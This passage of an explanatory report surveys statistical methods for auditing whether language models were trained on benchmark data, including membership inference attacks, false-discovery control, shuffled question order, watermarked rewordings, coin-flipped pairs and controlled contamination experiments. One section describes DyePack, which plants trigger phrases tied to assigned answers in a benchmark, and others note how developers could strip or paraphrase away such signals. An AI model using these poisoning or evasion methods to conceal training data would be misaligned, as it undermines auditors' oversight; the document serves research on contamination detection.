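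Finally, the auditor may want a list of documents that were probably in the training data. Testing 100 clean documents at the 5% level would produce about five false accusations. Niu and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false accusations on the list. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method that sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which

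p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ (r/m) × q

It then lists the r documents with the smallest p-values. If the clean documents are exchangeable with the reference documents, the false discovery rate is at most q times the share of clean documents in the collection. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposed an earlier method with the same aim.

The guarantee limits the average share of errors over many audits to q, so a particular list can contain a larger share. If the developer used none of the documents, every document listed is an error, and q limits the chance that the auditor lists any. At q = 10%, the auditor could still wrongly accuse that developer in up to one audit out of ten.

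The list also requires many reference documents. With m = 100, q = 10% and 99 reference documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the list will either be empty or contain at least ten documents. To be able to list just one document, the auditor needs 999 reference documents.

Niu and colleagues tested the framework on models whose training data they knew. They drew collections of 30, 50 or 100 documents, used a 5% level for the collection test and set q to 10%. When half of the documents had been in the training data, the results were:

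| Documents | Model | Collections detected | Training documents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers, used in pretraining | Pythia-6.9B | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
| Synthetic articles, used in ten rounds of fine-tuning | Pythia-2.8B | 96.7% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical questions and answers, used in two rounds of fine-tuning | Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | about 75% |

An auditor could thus detect most collections of scientific papers but identify few of the individual papers. Even when the model had been trained on every paper in a collection, the list contained only about 11% to 13% of them.

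### When exchangeability fails

Niu and colleagues also calculate how much a poor match can raise the limits on the false-positive rate and the false discovery rate. Each limit rises by at most δ, the largest difference between the probability of any event under the true distribution of all the scores and its probability under an exchangeable distribution. If δ is 10%, a 5% limit on the false-positive rate rises to at most 15%.

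This guarantee is useful when δ is small, but δ describes all the scores together and can grow quickly with the number of items. Suppose the scores of clean test items are normally distributed with a mean 0.05 standard deviations above that of the reference samples. Compared with an ideal case in which both groups have the reference distribution, δ is about 2% for one test item but about 79% for 2,470 items. The limit on the false-positive rate of a 5% test is then 84%, close to the 80% rate that the same mismatch produced in the earlier audit example with 2,470 items and a known clean average.

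In their medical experiment, Niu and colleagues changed the reference set to include more long answers. The false discovery rate then exceeded the intended 10% in collections where a tenth of the records had been in the training data. They could measure this because they knew which records the model had been trained on. An outside auditor cannot calculate δ for a suspect benchmark, since that would require knowing how its items would have scored if the model had not been trained on them. The auditor can use the theorem to work out how a mismatch would affect the error rate, but still needs an independent reason to believe that the mismatch is small.

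### How a developer can dispute a claim

An accused developer can test the auditor's method on similar material. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a trial in which an auditor presents a list of records and a low overall false-positive rate. The developer responds with records that closely resemble those on the list but were certainly not in the training data. In Rezaei and Liu's experiments with image classifiers, attacks wrongly flagged such lookalikes at rates far above their overall false-positive rates. They conclude that the attacks can identify a kind of record that the model has memorised, but can't reliably identify which record of that kind was in the training data.

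Rezaei and Liu compare this problem with forensic science. Laboratories calculate the chance of a coincidental DNA match for the relevant population, because genetic variants are more common in some groups than in others. In earlier studies of firearm matching, the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the options. When a study removed this guarantee, the false-positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5%.

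For a benchmark, the developer could commission new questions with the same topics and format. If the test also flags these, the original result may show only that the model is good at such questions. An auditor can prepare for this objection by running the same check before making an accusation.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, study a different defence, in which the developer argues that training without the disputed record could have produced practically the same model. They could support this argument for most records in small image-classification models, but not for records that were very unlike the rest of the training data. This suggests that a developer would find it harder to use this defence for a random string than for an ordinary exam question. Even when the defence succeeds, it shows only that the model could have arisen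 without the record, not that it did. The study did not cover language models or claims about whole datasets.

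## Tests that build randomness into the benchmark

When an auditor looks for comparison texts only after a benchmark is public, the developer can object that even a model that was never trained on the benchmark would have treated it differently from the comparison texts. The benchmark's publisher can remove this objection by making a random choice before release and recording it. A model that was not trained on the published material cannot depend on that choice, so the auditor can calculate how often such a model would seem to favour it by chance.

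### The rank lemma

Suppose that a publisher prepares N versions of a text, draws one at random and publishes only that one. An auditor later computes the probability that a suspect model gives to each version and ranks them from highest to lowest. If the developer did not train on the published version, then

P(the published version is in the top k) ≤ k/N

The proof by Zhang and colleagues is short. Any model ranks at most k of the N versions in its top k. A clean model does not depend on which version was drawn for publication, so each version is equally likely to be the published one, and the chance that the published version is in the model's top k is at most k/N. This holds for every clean model the developer might have trained, so it also holds on average. The auditor does not have to retrain anything or know what else was in the training data.

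The lemma holds even if a clean model has an unusually low loss on one of the N versions, as in Zhang and colleagues' earlier example. This causes a false positive only if the publisher happened to draw that version, and k/N already includes that risk.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to an article. If the number is among the 1,000 to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of a billion possible numbers, the p-value is one in a million. The auditor can save effort by calculating the p-value from the published number's rank among randomly drawn alternatives, as Niu and colleagues do with reference documents. With 999 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

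The publisher must give every version the same chance of being chosen, and the draw must not affect the training data except through the published version itself. A randomly chosen name for Harry Potter would fail the second condition, because millions of people have since used that name in their own writing. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a meaningless string, such as one hidden in a web page's code, which few people will see but a scraper will collect. A judge would also want to know that the publisher made the draw before the developer trained the model. The publisher can show this by posting a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret record of the draw on the day of release.

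A single choice between two versions cannot give a p-value below 1/2. The publisher therefore needs one draw from a very large set, or many separate draws from small ones.

### Random strings

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) applies the lemma almost directly. The publisher adds the same secret random string to many documents, and the auditor, who needs gray-box access, compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on new random strings. In models with 70 million parameters, the signal grew quickly with the number of marked documents but hardly at all beyond 200. Longer strings were easier to detect because an average over more tokens varies less by chance. A larger training set weakened the signal in these small models but barely changed it in a model with 410 million parameters.

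Wei and colleagues tested whether this works at a larger scale on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. Programmers' posts in that data contain hashes, which are long codes that look random. They tested frequent hashes as if a publisher had planted them, and estimate that detection is reliable for hashes that occur at least 90 times. Some 128-character hashes needed far fewer occurrences. One that occurred 12 times differed from random strings by ten standard deviations. Two others occurred often but were hard to detect, because most of their occurrences were in a single document and so fell in few separate training steps.

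A string attached to a benchmark file is weaker evidence about whether a model was trained on the questions, because a developer could delete the string and keep the questions, and the test would then find nothing. The publisher can make this harder by putting the randomness into the benchmark itself.

### The order of the questions

The simplest way to build randomness into a benchmark is to shuffle the questions before release. A benchmark with 1,000 questions has 1,000! possible orders, and a clean model should not systematically assign the published one a higher probability than the others. Oren and colleagues join all the questions into one long text and compute its log-probability in the published order and in many random shuffles. The p-value again comes from the rank of the published order among the shuffles.

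This permutation test needs many shuffles to produce very small p-values. With 100 shuffles, p cannot fall below about 0.01, and a p-value of 10⁻¹¹ would take about 100 billion shuffles. The model must also assign the published order a higher probability than nearly every shuffle, but some shuffles may get a high probability for unrelated reasons, such as two duplicate questions ending up next to each other.

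Oren and colleagues therefore developed a sharded test, which makes many smaller comparisons:

1. Divide the benchmark into blocks of adjacent questions.
2. Compute the log-probability of each block in the published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block several times and average the resulting log-probabilities.
4. Subtract this average from the value in step 2.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the differences are above zero on average.

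For a clean model, the expected difference is zero. If the difference averages 0.5 across 50 blocks, with a standard deviation of 1, the model gives the published order only about 1.6 times the typical probability of a shuffled one. But the average is 3.5 standard errors above zero, and the p-value is about 0.0005. The sharded test has no minimum p-value, but its false-positive rate is only approximately correct, and the proof assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution.

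Oren and colleagues tried both tests on a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They trained it from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia, and planted ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 questions in the training data:

| Copies of each test set | Test sets | Permutation test, p | Sharded test, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | about 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
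| 50 | 3 | about 0.01 | too small to compute |
| 100 | 1 | about 0.01 | too small to compute |

Both tests detected every set that occurred at least ten times, but neither detected a set that occurred only once. In a further experiment with one, two, four and seven copies, the sharded test detected some sets that occurred twice, and Oren and colleagues put the detection threshold at around four copies. It was an open question whether any test could reliably detect a single copy in this model, and they released the model so that others could try.

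In 2023, Oren and colleagues also audited four public models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Each benchmark file took about 12,500 log-probability queries (50 blocks with 250 shuffles each). For seven of the eight benchmarks, the only significant result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They warned against treating this as proof because they had run about 30 tests, and 0.001 is right at the edge of significance after correcting for that number. They also could not count how many other tests they had tried while developing the method.

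MMLU, a collection of 57 exams, was harder to audit because the questions in some of its files did not seem to be in random order. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 files on which the test flagged models that could not have trained on MMLU. For the rest, the combined p-values were 0.014 for LLaMA2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They regard these results as hints, since choosing files this way invalidates the test's guarantee.

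An auditor can't be certain that an old benchmark's order was random unless the publisher recorded how the questions were ordered. If they are numbered or sorted by topic, even a model that was never trained on the benchmark can assign a higher probability to the published order. As a check, Oren and colleagues ran the same tests on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical papers, and found nothing significant. They urge publishers to shuffle every new benchmark and to say so, which takes little effort and leaves the questions unchanged.

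A developer can easily destroy this evidence, even unintentionally, by reshuffling the questions or training on each one separately. The model then learns the questions but not their order, so the test can miss a model that has memorised every answer.

### Watermarked questions

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, put the random signal into the wording of the questions. The publisher asks a language model to reword each question. For each token the model writes, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, the "green list", and the software raises the probability of the tokens on it. The reworded question therefore contains more green tokens than expected by chance. With a strong watermark, about 70% to 80% of the tokens may be green.

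To audit a model, the publisher feeds it the watermarked questions and records its top predicted token at each position. The way the key divides the vocabulary at that position doesn't affect a clean model's prediction, so the prediction is green half the time. A model trained on the questions reproduces some of their word choices, so its predictions are green slightly more often. For a clean model, the number of green predictions follows a binomial distribution if the publisher counts repeated combinations of tokens only once.

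Even a small excess of green predictions can be statistically significant when there are many predictions. In one test, 53% of about 47,000 predictions were green. That is three points above chance, or 13 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹.

Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, and inserted three watermarked benchmarks up to 16 times. The table gives the p-value and, in brackets, the increase in accuracy in percentage points:

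| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

At four copies, the test was inconclusive for ARC-Challenge, which has the least text. Smaller models needed more copies for the same effect. On MMLU, the score rose by about six points and p-values were around 10⁻⁵ with four copies in the model with 1 billion parameters, eight in one with 360 million and 16 in one with 135 million. In these experiments, contamination was therefore easy to detect by the time it had badly inflated the score. This may not hold if a developer trains only on the answers, because the model can then learn them without learning the wording of the questions. Sander and colleagues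 acknowledge that their test would miss this.

The auditor needs gray-box access to get the suspect model's predictions at every position of a text. If the suspect model divides text into tokens differently from the model that reworded the questions, the auditor can score only the tokens that both use, which lowers the test's power.

### Published and private rewordings

Sander and colleagues' test asks whether the model has picked up a secret pattern. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, compare the published questions with alternatives that the publisher kept back. The publisher generates several rewordings of the benchmark, each watermarked with a different key, then publishes one at random and keeps the others private. For each question, the auditor computes

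d = perplexity of the published wording − average perplexity of the private wordings

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so training on the published wording should make d negative. A paired t-test checks whether the average d is below zero. Pairing removes much of the variation between questions, because a difficult question is difficult in all its wordings.

Rastogi and colleagues continued the training of Pythia 1B on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks once each. STAMP's p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ for MMLU to 7 × 10⁻⁶ for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without watermarks they ranged from 0.02 to 0.001, so the unusual wording that watermarks introduce makes the questions easier to detect. Without pairing, only the GSM8K result was significant. Dataset inference detected only two of the four benchmarks, even with unseen questions from the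 same source for comparison. About 600 questions were enough for STAMP to reach a p-value of around 0.001, and using more than five private rewordings added little.

These results seem to solve a problem with the order test, which failed when the training data contained only one copy of the benchmark. But the two experiments also used different training setups. Rastogi and colleagues started from a model that already had general language skills instead of training one from scratch, and they added the benchmarks to a third as much text as Oren and colleagues used.

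Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) report in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that STAMP's false-positive rate is also too high. They applied it to clean models with 1,000 random choices of keys. On MMLU, a test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate flagged clean models 15.8% of the time. The original version, which also limits the influence of extreme values, exceeded the nominal rate for every model and benchmark they tried. Rastogi and colleagues had found no false positives in a dozen tests on Pythia 1B, but this is weak evidence that the rate is acceptable. Even with a 15.8% false-positive rate, a dozen independent tests would produce no false positives about one time in eight.

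The rank lemma helps explain the error. If the publisher draws one key for the whole benchmark from a set of five, a clean model has a one-in-five chance of favouring the published version overall, however many questions there are. For instance, a key might favour common words and so make every published question slightly more predictable. The t-test treats each question as separate evidence, although they all share the same draw.

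### Coin-flipped pairs

A separate random draw for each question solves this problem. The publisher writes two versions of every question, flips a coin to choose which one to publish, and keeps the other private. Huang, Gong and Reiter proposed this design for data of any kind in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (2024), and it can use any score that tends to be higher for training data. The coin flips work as they do in the one-run privacy audits of Steinke and colleagues, except that they decide what is published instead of what the developer trains on.

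The auditor counts the pairs in which the model gives the published version the higher probability. For a clean model, each pair has a 50% chance of being counted. The total over n pairs therefore follows a Binomial(n, ½) distribution, whatever probabilities the model assigns and however much the pairs differ.

Suppose that training makes the model favour the published version in 55% of pairs. A yes/no outcome with a 50% rate has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the efficacy is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the item budget is

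m ≈ (2.486/0.1)² ≈ 620

With 620 pairs, the auditor flags a model that favours the published version in at least 331 of them. A clean model does this about 5% of the time, and the contaminated model about 80% of the time. The number of pairs needed depends heavily on how strong the effect is:

| Pairs in which the model favours the published version | Pairs needed for 80% power at τ = 5% |
|---|---|
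| 51% | 15,500 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 55% | 620 |
| 60% | 150 |

If the developer trained on only half of the published questions, the 55% would fall to 52.5% and the auditor would need about 2,470 pairs. The auditor needs no other reference samples, because the coin flip fixes the average for a model that never trained on the questions at exactly 50%.

Counting wins ignores how large each difference is. To account for size, an auditor can add up the differences, then repeatedly swap the labels "published" and "private" at random within each pair to see how often other coin flips would give a total at least as high. Unlike STAMP's t-test, this test remains valid when the differences have an unusual distribution.

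The publisher can pair two wordings of the same question or two different questions. Rastogi and colleagues argue that articles about a question's topic don't bias a comparison between two wordings, because they help the model with both. But training on one wording probably also makes the other more predictable, which shrinks the difference the auditor is looking for. Two different questions avoid this overlap, but people will discuss only the published ones, and the publisher has to write twice as many.

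Power also depends on how much of the training data carries the signal. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reports a test of Huang, Gong and Reiter's method on an image classifier. The method always succeeded when 1% of the training images carried marks, but only 20% of the time when 0.1% did. When the auditor saw only the predicted label instead of the probabilities, the rate fell to 5%. These percentages do not apply to language models, but a benchmark usually makes up far less than 0.1% of pretraining text.

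### Planted answers

Auditors of commercial models often see only generated text. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed for this situation. The benchmark's publisher adds questions that contain a trigger phrase, such as "Go with your gut feeling", and randomly assigns an answer to each phrase. In the published file, every question with that phrase has the assigned answer, even if it is wrong. A model trained on the file tends to learn to associate the phrase with that answer.

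The auditor asks the model the planted questions and finds its most frequent answer for each phrase. A phrase counts as a hit if that answer matches the assigned one. With K possible answers and B phrases, the number of hits for a clean model follows a Binomial(B, 1/K) distribution. This holds even if the model always answers "C" when unsure, because the publisher assigned the answers at random.

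Take eight phrases with ten possible answers each. The chance that a clean model produces at least six hits is

28 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9² + 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ ≈ 0.0000234

The chance that a clean model matches at least six of the eight phrases is the sum of its chances of exactly six, seven and eight hits. There are 28 ways to choose which six phrases match and eight ways to choose seven. The total is about 1 in 43,000. An auditor who accepts a 5% false-positive rate could flag any model with three or more hits, which a clean model produces 3.8% of the time.

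Cheng and colleagues observed six hits in an experiment where they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 1,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, mixed with 5,200 questions from another benchmark. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for one pass over a single benchmark, with a tenth of its questions planted. On MMLU-Pro, four of the contaminated models produced eight hits out of eight and the other produced seven. No clean model produced more than one.

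A single phrase would have been much less convincing. When Cheng and colleagues used only one, two of the five clean models gave the assigned answer. Every audit of the benchmark relies on the same random draw, so if several clean models default to the same letter, drawing that letter can make all of them look contaminated. The calculated false-positive rate is correct for each model, but the false positives can occur together.

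The method also works for open-ended instructions, to which Cheng and colleagues assigned opening phrases such as "Ah, an interesting one!" instead of letters. With six triggers, the weakest result from a contaminated model was four hits, which a clean model would produce about once in 800 draws.

These experiments all involved fine-tuning on at most a few million tokens. Cheng and colleagues lacked the computing power to test whether the associations survive pretraining on billions of tokens. The method is also harder to use on small benchmarks, because each phrase needs several planted questions. *RepoMark* (2025) describes the same problem for code, where a repository may contain too few files for planted patterns to leave a detectable effect.

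### Random word pairs

Planted answers are wrong most of the time, so a publisher may prefer a signal that doesn't change the answers. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang use a signal based on which words occur together in the questions. The publisher lists fairly common words from the benchmark and draws 250 pairs at random as a secret key. GPT-5 then edits the questions so that the words in each pair occur together more often, though not necessarily side by side. For example, "Which best describes what keeps the Moon orbiting around Earth?" became "Which is found by scientists to best describe what keeps the Moon circling Earth?"

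Without showing the model any of these questions, the auditor sends the request "Please generate a QA question" 20,000 times and measures how strongly each pair of words is correlated across the outputs. The auditor then subtracts the correlation in the original benchmark and counts the pairs for which the remainder exceeds a threshold. If 2% of all possible pairs exceed it, a clean model would have about five of the 250 secret pairs among them on average, and would have 12 or more in only about one draw in 200. The exact probability comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

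This p-value is valid for any model and any method of generating text, even if the outputs depend on one another, because the only randomness it uses is the draw of the key. When Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang tried 1,000 random keys on two clean models, the false-positive rate generally stayed below the chosen level.

They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, making three passes over the data. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test detected the benchmark in 58 of 60 runs. A version of Sander and colleagues' test that uses only generated text detected it in 10 of 60. For Llama-3-8B, 5,000 queries were enough to bring the p-value below 0.01 on all three benchmarks.

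Other training data weakened the signal, especially in small models. When the watermarked questions made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning tokens, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7%, it was below 0.05 only for the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, and only just for the larger one, at 0.048. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang did not test pretraining, and neither did Cheng and colleagues.

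*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes another black-box test, in which the publisher hides pairs of invisible character sequences in a text. Each pair has a "cue" and a "reply". The auditor sends the model the cue and checks whether it produces the matching reply more readily than replies the publisher never used. The test detected 96.7% of marked texts used in fine-tuning, with no false positives. A developer could remove the marks by stripping unusual characters from the training data.

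### Damage to the benchmark

All of these designs except shuffling change the benchmark, and some of the changes affect what it measures. Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which people cannot distinguish but a model receives as different tokens. In Rastogi and colleagues' tests, the substitution lowered Gemma-2 2B's score on TriviaQA from 52.7% to 23.6%, while STAMP's rewordings lowered it only to 51.9%.

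Rewording can make questions easier, harder or incoherent. Sander and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 38% to 42% after rewording. It rose just as much when the reworded questions had no watermark, so the rewording itself caused the increase. Mathematics questions are especially hard to reword because there are few ways to state them without changing the problem.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang used another language model to check whether edited questions kept their original correct answers. About 96% passed with the researchers' local edits, compared with 82% to 92% for full rewordings with a green-list watermark. At 96%, a benchmark of 1,000 questions would still contain about 40 doubtful ones. The models' average scores changed by only about half a point, but averages can hide errors in individual questions, so a publisher would still need people to check the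 edits.

DyePack's planted questions have a different drawback. Anyone who grades a model with the published file will mark its answers to those questions against random answers. The publisher can leave the planted questions out of the official score, but must keep secret which ones they are so that developers can't remove them.

### Secrecy and evasion

A publisher has to prepare all of these signals before release, so they don't work for benchmarks that are already public, unless the publisher happened to shuffle the questions. The publisher must also keep the secrets for as long as the benchmark is in use. To audit with STAMP or coin-flipped pairs, the auditor has to send the private versions to the suspect model. If a company runs that model on its own servers, it could keep the texts and train later models on them, which would erase the difference that the test measures. The word-pair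 test avoids this risk because the auditor's request contains nothing secret.

Most of these tests detect training on text that is close to the published wording. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang deleted words, substituted synonyms or inserted emojis in 20% to 30% of the text before fine-tuning Llama-3-8B. Their test still gave average p-values of 0.03 or lower, while STAMP's often rose above 0.05. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their test works if a developer rewrites everything, and they cite a proof that no watermark can survive arbitrary rewriting. A developer could translate the benchmark or have another model restate every question, and the trained model could then learn the answers without being trained on the published order, wording or planted phrases.

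## Experiments that contaminate a model on purpose

Researchers can measure how strong a trace training on a text leaves in a model by training one themselves and choosing at random which texts to include, much as privacy auditors do with canaries. An outsider cannot measure this in a released model without knowing which items the developer trained on.

### The trace of a single exposure

The first controlled results came in 2024, when *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* reported that several attacks on Pythia models barely beat guessing. This could be because training leaves almost no trace of a single text, or because the attacks were too crude to find it. They required little compute and no new models, whereas the strongest attacks on other kinds of model compare the target with many models trained for the purpose.

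Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested LiRA, an attack that requires a lot of computation. They trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on web text. For each attack they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the same pool of texts. About half of these models had trained on any given text, so the researchers could see how the text's loss varied among models that had trained on it and among those that had not. LiRA computes how much better the target model's loss fits the losses of the models that had trained on the text than the losses of those that had not. This approximates the likelihood ratio separately for each text, which removes much of the natural difference between easy and difficult texts.

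LiRA clearly beat guessing, but not by much. Hayes and colleagues trained each model for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. The AUROC was 0.592 for the model with 10 million parameters, 0.699 for 85 million, 0.689 for 302 million, 0.547 for 489 million, 0.654 for 604 million and 0.553 for 1 billion. They had expected the AUROC to stay roughly the same across model sizes and could not fully explain the drops. More reference models would hardly have helped, since in a test on a 140-million-parameter model, doubling their number from 128 to 256 raised the AUROC by only 0.2%.

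The attack did better when the models trained on the same texts more than once. Against a model with 44 million parameters, its AUROC was 0.620 after one pass over the training set. With half the training set and two passes, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUROC rose to 0.744. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after the first of ten passes to 0.797 after the last.

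Even LiRA's most confident guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts that it rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training data, 713 were there and 287 were not. Even the easiest of the 713 to extract by prompting would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A model can therefore carry a detectable trace of a text that it practically never reproduces, so failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it.

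These results are poor evidence about any one text but more useful for a whole benchmark. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on language models, but only when the auditor pools many documents. The number of items needed supports this. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.553 corresponds to an efficacy of about 0.19. An auditor would then need about 170 items if every item had been exposed, but about 17,400 if only a tenth had. An outside auditor could not train LiRA's reference models, but Hayes and colleagues regard LiRA's accuracy as an upper limit on what attacks that need less computation could achieve in the same setting.

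### More copies, larger models, more data

Benchmark questions often appear in many places on the web, so a single exposure may be the wrong case to study. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They trained two versions of each model, one on the web text alone and one on the same text plus book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. To keep the counts accurate, they also searched the web text for existing copies and removed the matches.

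They then compared the added texts with those assigned to appear zero times. The table gives the AUROC for MMLU questions in the models trained on 500 billion tokens, using Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob and generally the best of the four scores they tried. It also shows how many items an audit would need for 80% power if a tenth of the benchmark had been exposed and the clean average were known. These item counts were calculated for this report by converting each AUROC to an efficacy, again assuming normal scores with equal spread.

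| Copies of each question | AUROC, 1B model | Items needed | AUROC, 8B model | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.522 | about 100,000 | 0.580 | 7,600 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 15,600 | 0.731 | 820 |
| 16 | 0.681 | 1,400 | 0.943 | 120 |
| 64 | 0.887 | 210 | 0.994 | under 100 |
| 256 | 0.996 | under 100 | 0.986 | under 100 |

For the larger model, going from one copy to four cuts the required number of items by a factor of about nine. A benchmark of 1,000 questions would be too small to reveal that a tenth of them had appeared once in training, but large enough if that tenth had appeared four times. The smaller model needs roughly four times as many copies to show a comparable effect. Oren and colleagues' item-order test also began to work at around four copies, in a model with 1.4 billion parameters.

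The table's AUROC of 0.522 may be noise. When Wei and colleagues ran the same comparison on the 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on none of the questions, they got 0.510 for the group assigned one copy and 0.450 for the much smaller group assigned 256 copies. The table's smallest item counts are also too low, because the formula used to calculate them is inaccurate for small audits.

More training data weakens the trace a text leaves in a model. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised almost every kind of text less well when it trained on 500 billion tokens than when it trained on 100 billion. Memorisation therefore depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the training data, not just on the number of copies. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble runs. The most capable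 commercial models are probably also much larger than 8 billion parameters, which would strengthen the trace, and none of these experiments shows which effect is stronger at that scale. Later training and deliberate concealment by a developer can also weaken the trace of earlier exposure.

### A limit on what a model can store

One explanation for the effect of training data is that a model can store only a limited amount of detail. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models, with up to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. Each token came from a list of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits of information, which gave a 64-token sequence 704 bits. If the researchers could use a trained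 model's probabilities to describe the sequence in 600 bits, the model had stored 104 bits about it.

The total amount each model memorized rose as Morris and colleagues added sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A rough calculation shows why a single exposure is so hard to detect. If a model with 8 billion parameters had the same capacity per parameter and spread it evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, it would store about 0.2 bits about a 100-token question. That would make the question only about 14% more probable than if the model had never seen it, whereas the log-probabilities of clean questions of that length can easily differ by dozens of bits. Real models don't spread their capacity evenly, and they use much of it for general patterns.

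The researchers found that membership inference on ordinary web text became harder as the training set grew relative to the model's capacity. They fitted an S-shaped curve to these results and used it to predict how well a simple cutoff on the loss would work on larger models. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were in the training set with the share of training texts that were flagged. Random guessing scores 0.5 in their setup.

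| Model | Training passages | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 125M parameters | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 125M parameters | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.5B parameters | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.5B parameters | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.5B parameters | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The curve was accurate at both ends but overestimated the attack's success in the middle. With 64-token passages, the largest training set for each model contained only about 7 tokens per parameter, and the attack already did little better than guessing. Developers now use 100 or more tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues conclude that a loss cutoff cannot reliably identify the average training text in models trained on that much data.

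That conclusion fits the Hubble results for single copies. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which had about 60 training tokens per parameter, the plain loss gave an AUROC of 0.529 for MMLU questions that appeared once and 0.857 for those that appeared 16 times. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data, so their curve does not apply to questions that many websites have copied. The curve was also fitted to results from one simple attack, so it does not prove that a better test would fail.

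### Exact text, paraphrases and answers

Training data may contain a benchmark question in a different form from the one the auditor has. Shihab and colleagues measured how much this matters in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model. They continued its training for 400 steps on general text mixed with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They included four copies of each question, either in its exact form with the answer, as a paraphrase, with the words shuffled, or as the answer alone. They held out another 200 SQuAD questions for comparison.

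Exposed and unexposed questions can differ by chance even before training. To correct for this, the researchers paired each contaminated run with a clean run that used the same general text in the same order. They then subtracted the gap between the two groups of questions in the clean run from the gap in the contaminated run. They repeated this with five random seeds. The last column below gives the result of the item-budget formula for a tenth of the benchmark, using each effect as the efficacy.

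| What the model trained on | Effect, in standard deviations | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | about 610 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 | about 1,260 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 | about 3,200 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | no detectable effect |

The order was the same in all five repetitions, but the comparison is not entirely fair. After automatically checking the paraphrases for changes in meaning, the researchers could use only 138, compared with 200 questions for the other forms, and the amount of text also differed between forms. They describe the order as a consistent pattern, not as a measurement of the effect of form alone.

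The answer-only result shows why the clean runs were necessary. Before the subtraction, the gap was 0.19, which an auditor without a clean run would have mistaken for contamination, but the clean runs showed the same gap. The answers may still have done harm despite having no measured effect on the log-probability, since exposure to answers raised models' accuracy in Singh's experiments.

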